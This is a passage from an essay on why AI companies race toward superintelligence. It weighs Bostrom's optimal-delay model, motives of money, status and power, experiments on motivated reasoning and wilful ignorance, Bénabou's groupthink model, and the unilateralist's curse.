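Nobody has to choose between launching today and never launching. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom gives a formula for the best delay. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch, m₁ the yearly chance after a successful one, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. His formula amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

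(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

With 40 years left, m₀ is 1/40, and m₁ is 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year, r is about 0.105, and the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. After that, another year of safety work saves fewer expected years of life than ordinary deaths take away. The table gives some of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports.

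| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Age matters much more in choosing when to launch than in choosing between launching now and never. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and falls each year by a tenth of its current level. Someone with 10 years left to live does best to wait about 4 months and launch at a risk of 48 per cent, while someone with 60 years left does best to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is 13 per cent. If the older person is in charge, the younger one faces a much higher risk than she would choose for herself.

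These delays are probably too short, because the formula assumes people's yearly risk of dying stays the same as they age. An average of 40 years left then means 2.5 per cent of people die every year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76 per cent of the world's population a year. At that rate, the formula gives a best delay of 20 years instead of 9.4 in the 50 per cent example. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the best delay is somewhere between 9.4 and 20 years.

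Placing less value on distant years also lengthens the wait, because they make up most of the prize. If people discount each future year of life by 3 per cent, the delay in the same example rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. However, if life after the launch would be much better than life now, impatient people want the launch sooner.

Danger from rivals can also make people less patient. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent every year, humanity has only about a one-in-three chance of surviving to enjoy a reward that is ten years away. This makes restraint less attractive, as well as safety research that takes ten years to produce results. In the 50 per cent example, if a racer with 40 years left thought that rivals posed such a risk and that his own success would end it, he would do best to launch at once. His haste would then give his rivals the same reason to hurry.

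One difficulty with explaining the AI race by the wish to survive is that Bostrom's analysis gives comfortable, secure people more reason to wait, and AI company leaders are among them. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis are rich and between about 40 and 50. If the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, someone with 40 years left to live gains from waiting if he puts the present risk above 19 per cent. The wish to survive could therefore explain the hurry of a leader who thinks that the risk is fairly low or that safety work is going very slowly.

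The other difficulty is that a cure for ageing works no matter who discovers it. Someone whose only goal was to live for a thousand years would be happy for a rival to build superintelligence first, and would prefer the most careful rival. The desire to survive can explain why a racer wants the technology soon, but it explains why he wants to win only if he expects the winner to withhold the cure from others, or doesn't trust anyone else to build the technology safely.

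### When future people count

The best delay is much longer on the impersonal view. Bostrom (2003) calculated in *Astronomical Waste* that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for one billion years, 1 per cent of its future would be 10 million years, and a delay of a few decades would lose almost none of it.

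Delay has another drawback, since something else might destroy humanity first. Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and that superintelligence would end them. To give humanity the best chance of surviving, the launch in the 50 per cent example should wait about 38 years, until the risk from launching has fallen to a little under 1 per cent. On the person-affecting view, the wait was 9.4 years and the risk was 19 per cent.

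Some people reject the impersonal argument. The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that we should not treat AI as a special case because of the danger of extinction, but should use the tools we apply to other policy questions, such as housing or medicine. The disagreement was already clear in 2003, when Bostrom wrote that someone who counts only existing people has to weigh the risk of their dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe, and should therefore care more about speed.

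### Replies to Bostrom

One objection to the life-expectancy model is that it can favour a launch that most people would find monstrous. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. Suppose a technology would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years that people have now, so the model would favour launching it.

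Another part of the objection is that anyone who cares even a little about future generations should think a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain death of 97 per cent of people. Life expectancy is the same in both cases, but in the second, the 3 per cent who survive can have children and rebuild.

Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing some people so that others can live longer creates a terrible inequality, which a danger shared by everyone does not. That is a fair point, but he thereby concedes that life expectancy is not enough to settle the question. The objection is weaker against the model as an account of selfish conduct, because a person who cared only about his own lifespan, and had the same chance as anyone else of surviving, would be indifferent between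 the two offers.

People also care about things other than how long they live. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that the model leaves out most of what they want. He suspects that the average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would reject even 1 per cent and think the question mad. He also argues that nobody should take such a risk without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

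Bostrom does consider what people want for their families, but he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. A grandmother may accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, while the young may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents. His argument covers only relatives who are already alive. Many people also want the world to continue after everyone they know is dead, and no opposite wish cancels that one.

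Even a modest concern for later generations would lead people to wait much longer. In the 50 per cent example, launching at the best moment for existing people gives them an average of about 910 more years of life. If they gave up a tenth of that for the sake of people not yet born, they could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk would fall from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

There may also be other ways to live longer. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing, developed without superintelligence, would justify launching superintelligence much later. A racer who wanted only to survive would have a strong reason to fund that research and postpone the AI race.

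### Money, status and power

Money, status and power are better reasons than survival to want to be first, though survival may be a reason to hurry. Bostrom mentions that people who take part in a successful launch might gain a disproportionate share of the profits and glory, and that some people may want to speed up AI for glory, profit or influence. He leaves these motives out of his calculations.

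Suppose a founder owns shares worth 10 billion dollars. A year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point but cost him a tenth of his shares, or 1 billion dollars. If he would give up all 10 billion to escape certain death, and values smaller risks in proportion, the extra safety is worth only 100 million dollars to him, so he refuses to wait. If eight billion other people would each pay 100 dollars for the same reduction, it is worth 800 billion dollars to them, but there is nobody to collect their money and offer to pay him to wait.

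Money alone is a rather weak motive for someone who is already very rich. Bostrom remarked in 2003 that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less. A founder with 10 billion dollars could lose half of it and still live the same way. For employees and smaller investors, a rise in the share price may pay for a house or an early retirement, so money probably explains their conduct better than that of the people at the top.

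Status, unlike money, depends on rank. Only one company can be the first to build a superintelligence, even if it splits a trillion dollars with a rival. This limits what Tan's proposal to share the prize could achieve, since someone who wanted to be remembered as the inventor would still lose if a rival built it first.

Power can depend even more directly on continued progress. A transport minister who postpones a bridge keeps his post, but the head of an AI company who postpones a new model may lose much of his influence, because investors, researchers and governments pay attention to him largely in the expectation that his company will build the next important system. Investors can withdraw their support, researchers who want to work on the best models can join a rival, and a board that wants faster progress can replace him.

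A leader therefore loses a lot by slowing down, even if the delay does the world little harm. In Grace's terms, he has more to lose than an ordinary employee, because no other job would give him the same position. Resigning may also do little to reduce the risk if his successor resumes the work. A leader who expects to be replaced can tell himself that he would lose everything and achieve nothing by resigning or slowing down, and he may be right. This excuse is weaker for a founder who controls the votes on his board, because nobody can remove him for being careful.

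Only some of this pressure comes from the race. If every rival disappeared, a leader who hurried only because of competition could slow down. But one who wanted power would still gain it sooner by going fast, and other people would still bear most of the danger. Rivals may even restrain such a leader by limiting how much power he can expect from success.

It is hard to tell how much these motives matter to any particular leader. Haggstrom believes that glory and ambition probably drive Amodei more than commercial incentives do. He points to an essay whose closing paragraph, as he reads it, casts its writer as a kind of superhero leading humanity to safety. That is weak evidence, because a person who sincerely wanted to protect humanity might write the same paragraph. Founders' private papers may reveal more about what they wanted, though people can be mistaken about their own motives.

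## The view that racers persuade themselves

On this view, people who want to build a technology come to believe, partly because they want to, that it is safe enough or that it is safest in their hands. Mistaken about their own motives, they may race without thinking that they are trading anyone's safety for their own gain. This view assumes less selfishness than the previous one, because someone who would be ashamed to endanger strangers for money may still do it once she believes that the danger is small.

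A small change in a developer's estimate of the risk may be enough to change her decision. Suppose she values humanity's future 200 times as much as her own career, and could remove a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe by giving that career up. By the rule from Grace's example, stopping is worth two careers to her and she gives up only one, so she stops. If she came to believe the risk was 0.4 per cent, stopping would be worth only 0.8 of a career, and she would carry on. Nobody can measure the risk from a new kind of AI closely enough to tell her which figure is right.

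### Building a case that looks fair

Ziva Kunda, a psychologist then at Princeton, argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and reach it only if they can find the evidence. They do not notice that the wish has influenced which facts they considered, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda borrowed from two other psychologists.

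The head of a laboratory who hopes to release a new AI model this month may look for reasons to think it safe, and remember the tests it passed. If a colleague shows her a worrying result, she may look for flaws in the experiment, even though she accepted the encouraging results without checking them. She may then compare her laboratory with its most careless rival and conclude that hers is careful. Each step would seem reasonable to her, but if she had hoped to delay the release, she could have reached the opposite conclusion in the same way.

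Experiments support each of these steps. Kunda describes a study of selective memory that she ran with Rasyid Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong. They led some participants to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was, then asked them for memories that showed how introverted or extraverted they were. The participants led to value introversion recalled more introverted episodes, and recalled them sooner. The effect was limited, though, since in a related study extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait the researchers had presented as desirable.

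An experiment that Kunda published in 1987 is a good example of uneven scrutiny. Students read an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little, while heavy and light coffee drinkers among the men did not differ. The article's conclusion did not threaten the men, so they had no reason to resist it.

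People can also choose a standard that favours them. David Messick and Keith Sentis (1979) asked people to imagine that one person had earned 25 dollars for seven hours' work and another had worked for ten hours. Those who imagined being the ten-hour worker thought 35.24 dollars was fair pay for the longer job, while those who imagined being the seven-hour worker thought 30.29 dollars was. Equal pay per hour would give the ten-hour worker 35.71 dollars, and equal pay per person would give 25. Both are respectable ideas of fairness, so each side could choose the one that suited it without feeling greedy. The word "safe" is at least as open to interpretation as "fair". A laboratory can get very different results by comparing itself with its rivals, its own past or a nuclear power station.

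This process has limits. In an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959), which Kunda cites, participants told somebody else that a dull task was very enjoyable. They later rated it 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, less than two points above the average of about −0.45 among people who had not had to praise it. If Kunda is right, wishes should have the most influence where evidence is thin or ambiguous. An engineer who wants a bridge to be safe has to reckon with load tables and a long record of collapses, but there is no record of past superintelligences to consult.

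Wanting to be accurate also reduces some biases. Philip Tetlock found that people who expected to justify their judgement to others were less swayed by what they read first, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. An auditor who arrives after a company's staff have made a decision may therefore do less good than one they expected from the start.

### What each side thinks it is owed

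Self-serving judgements can stop people from reaching an agreement that would benefit them all. In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993) gave students the file of a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was claiming 100,000 dollars from a driver. They randomly assigned each student to play the motorcyclist or the driver. Both sides read the same file, guessed what the judge had awarded, and then tried to settle. The motorcyclists' guesses averaged about 14,500 dollars higher than the drivers', although everyone could earn a bonus for guessing accurately.

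The timing of the bias suggests that the students were not exaggerating as a bargaining tactic. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a version of the experiment in which some students learned their role only after reading the file. Of those pairs, 6 per cent failed to settle, compared with 28 per cent of pairs who knew their roles beforehand. Exaggerating would have been equally useful to both groups, so the students who knew their side seem to have weighed the evidence differently while reading it. In another version, the researchers told students to list the weaknesses in their own case, and the failure rate fell from 35 to 4 per cent.

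Self-persuasion can prevent an agreement even when everyone in a race would gain from one. Suppose two companies could both do better by slowing down together. The leader thinks it fair to freeze everyone's position because it earned its lead. The company behind thinks it should have time to catch up because the leader has taken more risks. If each sincerely believes it deserves 60 per cent of the gain from an agreement, no division will satisfy both, and they will keep racing. Each may then conclude that the other never wanted to slow down.

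### Choosing not to know

People can keep a comfortable belief more easily if they avoid facts that might upset it. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). Each player chose whether to receive 6 dollars or 5. In the simplest version, players could see that taking 6 would leave a stranger with 1 dollar, while taking 5 would leave the stranger with 5. About three quarters of players chose the equal split.

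In another version, the stranger's payoffs were hidden at first. They were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case taking 6 dollars would be better for both. The player could click a button to find out, at no cost. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) recounts that 44 per cent chose without looking. Players who didn't look could take the 6 dollars and tell themselves that it might have done no harm.

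Other researchers have repeated this many times. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, where even the researchers could not link a choice to a person, so fear of what others would think can't be the whole explanation. The players may have been protecting their opinion of themselves. Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. They found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information about the effects on others, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they were given it.

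Some of this avoidance may have nothing to do with excuses. A player who does not look sees only that one option pays him more, so he will take the selfish option even if he failed to look because he was bored. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) gave the same people several kinds of choice. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5 per cent did not look at the hidden amounts. When they divided money between two charities and had nothing to gain themselves, 20.4 per cent still did not look. When one option was simply better, 13.5 per cent did not look.

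People may stay ignorant because they dislike hard choices or aren't paying attention. About 17 per cent of the participants behaved as the theory of excuses predicts, choosing generously when they saw all the amounts and selfishly when they could avoid looking. About 3 per cent did the reverse, which suggests that some of the 17 per cent were just inconsistent. Two thirds looked at everything in all three situations.

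How researchers present the choice also strongly affects how many people stay ignorant. Grossman and Hua report rates of ignorance between 16 and 73 per cent across 14 studies. In an earlier experiment by Grossman, ignorance was most common when players stayed ignorant by doing nothing, less common when they had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and least common when they would see the payoffs unless they asked not to. Similarly, if a company in a race will learn how dangerous its product is only when somebody proposes, funds and schedules a study, it can remain ignorant without anyone deciding that it should. If a rule required the study before every release, the company could skip it only if somebody asked for an exemption.

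AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and publish many of the results, so they have not chosen ignorance in this simple sense. They could still avoid an unwelcome answer by choosing which tests to run and how hard to look, but an outsider would struggle to tell this from a shortage of time.

### When nobody's refusal seems to matter

Marginal Revolution's blog post *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another version of Dana and colleagues' experiment, in which two players decide about the same stranger. Each player chooses between the selfish and the equal division, and the stranger gets the poor outcome only if both choose selfishly. Players were much more likely to be selfish than when they decided alone, although either could have protected the stranger by choosing the equal division.

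A racer who refuses to go ahead may protect nobody, since a rival can go ahead instead. Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech studied this case in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). They offered participants money to agree to the killing of a laboratory mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest had chosen, and the group's eight mice all died if at least one member agreed. A larger share of people agreed in the groups than alone.

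The strength of the replacement excuse here depends on how likely the other members are to refuse. A member who refuses saves the eight mice only if the other seven refuse as well. If each of them independently refuses with a probability of one half, the chance that all seven do is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. Refusing then saves a sixteenth of a mouse on average, so someone who would give up the money to save a whole mouse could take the money here without self-deception. But if each of the others refuses with a probability of 90 per cent, refusing saves 3.8 mice on average, nearly four times as many as when a person chooses alone. The average is more than one mouse whenever that probability is above about 74 per cent.

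The excuse therefore holds only if the belief about other people is correct. Falk and colleagues also asked participants how likely their own decision was to determine the outcome. Those who thought it less likely were more willing to choose the harmful option. This correlation does not show whether they reasoned honestly from a low opinion of their group or wanted the money and adopted that opinion to justify taking it.

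In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir found a limit to the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Their participants behaved more selfishly when somebody else could do the same thing in their place, but only where no social norm marked the selfish act as immoral. This fits ordinary experience. Few chemists would sell nerve gas to a criminal on the grounds that he could buy it elsewhere, but many people will take a well-paid job they have doubts about because someone else would take it.

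Norms in a racer's own circle may therefore matter a good deal. Engineers whose friends regard building more powerful AI as admirable, or at least normal, can use the excuse freely. If their profession came to regard it as shameful, some would probably refuse, even though refusing would achieve no more than it does now. However, the experiment involved modest sums and an anonymous partner, and such norms might not hold when people stand to make a fortune.

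### Thinking the worst of rivals

People can also excuse their conduct by deciding that others deserve no better. In *Conveniently upset*, Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015) tested this with a "corruption game". One player, the allocator, could take tokens from another, while the other player could accept a side payment in return for reducing the total to be shared. An allocator who thought the other player had taken this bribe could feel entitled to take more.

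The researchers let some allocators take up to eight tokens and others only two, without telling the other players. The other players could not react to this difference, so the two groups of allocators had no reason to hold different opinions of them. Yet the allocators who could take more tokens took more, and were also more likely to believe that the other player had taken the bribe, even when they could win a prize for being right.

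A bias of this kind could raise what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, and with it the risk of disaster. A mildly competitive team that persuaded itself that its rivals would do terrible things with AI would take more risks to beat them, even if it became no greedier. If its rivals did the same, each team's haste would also seem to confirm what the others thought of it.

However, attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, used a similar design with more participants and did not reproduce the main findings. If anything, the beliefs were biased the other way. Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2020), in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, examined three datasets, including Di Tella's, and found no evidence that people think worse of others than is warranted. They did find that people with more to gain from thinking badly of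 others had less positive beliefs about them than people with less to gain. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, broadly confirmed the original result but found a smaller effect.

Experiments give much weaker support to the idea that racers falsely convince themselves that their rivals are wicked than to the idea that racers avoid unwelcome facts. Rivals may also be as bad as the racers think, and no laboratory game can settle whether they are.

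### Convincing oneself in order to convince others

Besides justifying herself in her own eyes, the racer may have to convince other people, which gives her another reason to believe her own case. *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), by the psychologist William von Hippel and the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, argues that natural selection may have favoured people who deceived themselves first, because this made it easier to deceive others. A liar has to remember the truth while telling a different story and hide any sign of nerves, but someone who believes the story has to do neither. People also forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie if the story turns out to be false.

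One difficulty for this theory is that people are bad at spotting lies. In experiments they tell lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50, so it is not obvious that liars need to deceive themselves to succeed. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that these experiments mostly involve strangers with little at stake and no chance to ask questions. A chief executive who faces the same investors every quarter has a harder time deceiving them.

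Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the theory in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), with 688 participants in two experiments. Everyone took a difficult reasoning test. Half then learned that they could earn money by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. Before these meetings, the researchers privately asked all participants how well they thought they had done. Those who were about to persuade someone overestimated their performance more than the others did. The researchers also gave participants imprecise feedback, which by chance made some more confident than others. Those who gained confidence this way were more persuasive.

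These participants were judging their own ability, while the racers' crucial beliefs concern danger to other people. A later study by Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and van der Weele, *Self-Persuasion* (2022), is closer to the racers' situation. It took place at international debating competitions, where the organisers assign each team a side at random. Debaters became more likely to believe facts that favoured their assigned side, and more confident that it was the stronger one. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the opposing arguments and despite a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy.

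People who run AI companies argue one side for years, because they have to convince investors that the company can win, recruits that the work is worthwhile and governments that the company can be trusted. If an afternoon's debate can shift the beliefs of experienced debaters, even though they know their side was assigned at random, years of advocacy might shift beliefs further. But they might not, because chief executives also hear many more objections than debaters do and can lose their companies by believing something false.

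### How denial spreads

Racers also work among colleagues who have similar hopes. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, an essay on wilful ignorance, remarks that people keep biased beliefs much more easily when all their peers share them. Roland Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, explained in *Groupthink* (2013) how this can happen even when people feel no pressure to conform.

In his model, the members of a group work on a joint project. What each finally gets from it is

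θ × (α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others).

Here θ is the value of the project, which is negative if the project does harm, and α is the share of a member's outcome that depends on her own effort. Effort is either 0 or 1, and making the effort lowers her payoff by c. While the members wait for the result, someone who expects to gain 10 enjoys s × 10 in hope, and someone who expects to lose 10 suffers the same amount in dread. When bad news arrives, each member can face it or deny it, and denial lowers her payoff by m, for example through the strain of explaining the news away.

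Suppose a company is building a new AI system. For each member of staff, θ is 10 if the system is safe and −10 if it is not. Let α = 0.2, c = 1, m = 1 and s = 0.3. Tests show that the system is unsafe. A member who accepts this stops working on the system. One who denies it keeps working and looks forward to a gain of 10. The table shows a member's total payoff, depending on what her colleagues do.

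| | She faces the news | She denies it |
|---|---|---|
| All her colleagues face it | 0 | −1 |
| All her colleagues deny it | −10.4 | −9 |

If her colleagues face the news, the project stops, and she gets 0 by facing it too. If she denied it, she would gain 3 from hope but lose 1 to effort, 1 to strain and 2 to the damage her own work did. Her total would be −1, so she does better to face the news.

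If her colleagues deny the news, she loses 8 from their work whatever she believes. If she faces the truth, she also loses 2.4 to dread, for a total of −10.4. If she denies it, she has a final loss of 10 and costs of 2, partly offset by 3 in hope, for a total of −9, so she now does better to deny it. Either everyone faces the news and gets 0, or everyone denies it and gets −9, and in both cases nobody would gain by switching alone.

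When a share k of her colleagues deny the news, her gain from denying it is 0.3 × (10 + 8k) − 4, which is positive when k is above about 0.42. Realists start to deny the news when k is above that level, and deniers come to accept it when k is below.

Denial spreads here because it is harmful. The more her colleagues deny the danger, the worse the truth becomes, and the less she wants to know it. If the tests had instead shown only that the system was disappointing, with a θ of 2, her colleagues' overconfidence would do her some good and make the truth easier to bear. Her gain from denial would fall from 1.4 if nobody else denied the news to 0.92 if everybody did. Bénabou concludes that wishful thinking is contagious when it harms others and self-limiting when it helps them.

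His model also allows for people who are partly aware of their own self-deception. A member who knows that her colleagues explain away all bad news should not find their optimism very reassuring, since they would be just as optimistic if the system were unsafe. If everyone always denies bad news, she can rely only on what she believed before the tests. Suppose she believed there was an 80 per cent chance that the system was safe. She then expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, her hope is worth 1.8, and denial gives her −10.2, still slightly better than −10.4. If the chance was below about 77 per cent, denial would no longer be worthwhile. As in Kunda's account, a group can deceive itself only if it already had fairly good reasons to be hopeful.

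A race makes the members' position worse because they also depend on what other companies do. A realist can stop her own work, and might even stop her employer's, but if rivals carry on, the danger remains and she has to live with knowing about it. She can't escape it by resigning either. If the only risk were a collapse in the share price, she could sell her shares and face the truth calmly, but human extinction would kill her wherever she worked.

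Leaders influence this process more than their staff do. If a chief executive accounts for half of the effect that colleagues have on each member, his denial alone brings k to 0.5, and everyone else does better to join him in denial. One engineer among a thousand has almost no effect on k. Bénabou finds that in hierarchies both realism and delusion spread from the top down.

In the same example, people may resent a colleague who warns them, because a warning that convinces only one listener lowers her payoff from −9 to −10.4. If the warning convinces more than about 58 per cent of the staff, it becomes best for the rest to face the truth as well, and everyone ends up with 0. A company could therefore have good reason to promise in advance to protect dissenters, yet later find that few people want to listen to them.

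Bénabou's model shows that denial can spread in this way, but not how often it does. The result in the example depends on s, which nobody has measured for the staff of an AI company. If s is below 0.22, nobody denies the news, and if it is above 0.4, everyone does, whatever their colleagues do. Plain denial also fits the AI companies badly, since their leaders signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. If the leaders have persuaded themselves of something, they more likely underestimate the risk or believe that their own part in the race reduces it. There are serious arguments for that last belief, and it may be true.

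### Wishes or prior beliefs

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether motivation is needed to explain such patterns. As Kunda recounts, critics in the 1970s pointed out that every experiment on motivated reasoning until then could be explained another way. People might draw flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions more plausible.

Suppose two researchers read the same report of a dangerous fault in an AI system, and agree that such a report is four times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. Before reading it, the first put the chance of danger at 50 per cent and the second put it at 5 per cent. By the rules of probability, the first should now put it at 80 per cent and the second at about 17 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly, though the first may think the second is refusing to face facts. The second also has some reason to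 examine the report more closely, because a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake than an expected one.

Random assignment is the best answer to this objection. Chance decided who played the motorcyclist, who could take eight tokens and which side a debater argued, so the groups began with the same beliefs on average. Something about their position must have changed their minds. Sometimes the cause may have been what they paid attention to rather than what they wanted. A student who knows she will have to argue for the motorcyclist may read the file looking for arguments she can use, and then remember those best. This bias of attention would mislead her even if she had no desire to win.

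The experiments are also limited by their participants, most of whom were students or online volunteers playing for a few dollars. Larger stakes give people a stronger reason to deceive themselves, but may also give them a stronger reason to get the facts right, so the bias could be larger or smaller in a real race. Babcock and Loewenstein report some evidence from outside the laboratory, in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. When researchers asked both sides which other districts were comparable, the unions named districts with higher salaries than those the boards named. These negotiators were experienced and had a real interest in the result, but that interest may also have led them to answer tactically.

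Excuses also have less effect in some relationships than in others. *Resisting moral wiggle room* (2014) reports experiments in which players could choose whether to repay someone who had already treated them well or badly. Giving them an excuse for not repaying made no difference to how often they repaid. A company might therefore be less inclined to look for an excuse if its rivals had visibly kept their side of a bargain than if it regarded them as strangers.

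The experiments also do not reveal a type of person who deceives himself in every situation. Ahumada and colleagues repeated three well-known experiments on excuses, including those by Dana and colleagues and by Di Tella and colleagues. They found no connection between the excuses people used in one experiment and those they used in another, so an engineer who avoids reading a safety report does not necessarily think badly of rivals.

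Even a modest effect could matter in a race, because one racer speeding up may lead the others to do the same. As an illustration, suppose five careful companies each had a 16 per cent chance of persuading themselves to go fast, roughly the fall in altruism that Vu and colleagues found. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one company would do so is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58 per cent. Nobody knows whether the real figure is close to 16 per cent. The companies' staff also chose their jobs, and many were hopeful about the technology before they had any money or status at stake.

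## The view that honest error and selection are enough

On this view, a race can go wrong even if nobody in it is selfish or self-deceived. People who want only what is best for everyone will still disagree about how dangerous a technology is. Some will underestimate the danger by chance, and they are the people most likely to build it.

Honest error can cause a disaster even among teams that don't care who wins, because one of them may think an unsafe project is safe. Most of the race models, by contrast, depend on teams caring about winning.

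### One optimist is enough

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied what happens when any one of several well-meaning parties can do something that affects everyone. They call the tendency for harmful acts to occur in such situations the *unilateralist's curse*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not, but it took only one person who thought it was a good idea. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

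In their model, each party estimates what a project is worth to everyone, and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. The estimate is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose that the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of the estimates fall within 1 of the truth. A party will go ahead only if it overestimates the project by more than 1, which has a probability p of 16 per cent. If n parties make independent estimates, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

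1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This probability is 58 per cent for five parties and 82 per cent for ten. The arithmetic is the same as for five companies that each have a 16 per cent chance of persuading themselves to go fast, but here nobody wants to be persuaded.

The outcome depends on the highest estimate. The highest of ten estimates tends to be further above the truth than the highest of two, even though adding parties doesn't make anyone's judgement worse. For the same reason, the winner of an auction often pays too much.

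The result depends on how large the errors are compared with the harm. If the true value were −3 and the errors were no larger than before, the chance that at least one of the five parties went ahead would be less than 1 per cent. Honest error can therefore explain a disastrous project only if people are very bad at estimating its value.

Experts are sometimes too confident in their predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, surveyed research on such errors in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He describes a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be for its clay foundation to fail. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 per cent chance of including the right answer, but none of the seven ranges did. Engineers could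 draw on centuries of experience with embankments, but nobody has yet built a superintelligence to learn from.

The seven engineers may also have made similar mistakes, but the formula assumes that errors are independent. If all the parties made exactly the same error, the probability that the project went ahead would be 16 per cent, however many parties there were. AI researchers read the same papers and run many of the same tests, so for five companies the figure should be between 16 and 58 per cent. However, asking the other companies for their opinion is less useful when they share the same errors.

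### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose that each party should make itself less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. One way is for those able to carry out the project to hold a majority vote and respect the result, even if they still disagree with it. In the example with five parties, the project would then go ahead only if at least three overestimated it by more than 1. The probability of this is 3 per cent, compared with 58 per cent when each party decides for itself.

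Parties that cannot communicate can each require a higher estimate before going ahead. A party's decision to go ahead matters only if all the others have decided against, and in that case its estimate is probably too high. If good and bad projects are equally common, and their values vary about as much as the errors do, four parties should each go ahead only when their estimate is above 1. For a project worth −1, this reduces the probability that anyone goes ahead from 50 to 9 per cent. A project worth +1 would still go ahead 94 per cent of the time.

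One objection is that progress has often depended on people who ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the proposal, stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They answer that we may remember such people's successes better than their failures, and that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that some recklessness was useful.

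A better answer, I think, would be that it depends on how bad the worst projects are.

Suppose that nine projects in ten are worth +1, one is worth −1, and five parties judge them as before. The average gain per project is 0.84 if anyone can act alone, and only slightly more, 0.87, if a majority decides. Now suppose the bad project is worth −100, a level of harm that mavericks in the past could seldom cause. If the parties misjudge it just as often, letting anyone act alone brings an average loss of 4.9 per project, while majority voting still brings a gain of about 0.6.

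Rivalry makes deference much harder. In the model, a project has the same value whoever carries it out, but racers rarely believe this. A company may think that AGI would be worth −1 if a rival built it and +1 if the company built it, and losing a vote would not change that opinion.

Deference also fails if one party refuses to defer. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries voting on a scheme to cool the planet, but one of them intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that the other four might fairly exclude that country from the vote, but excluding it would not stop it. In a race, the four would also fall behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes conditions in which two states both prefer a mutual pause to a race for superintelligence, but each fears that the other will keep racing while it pauses.

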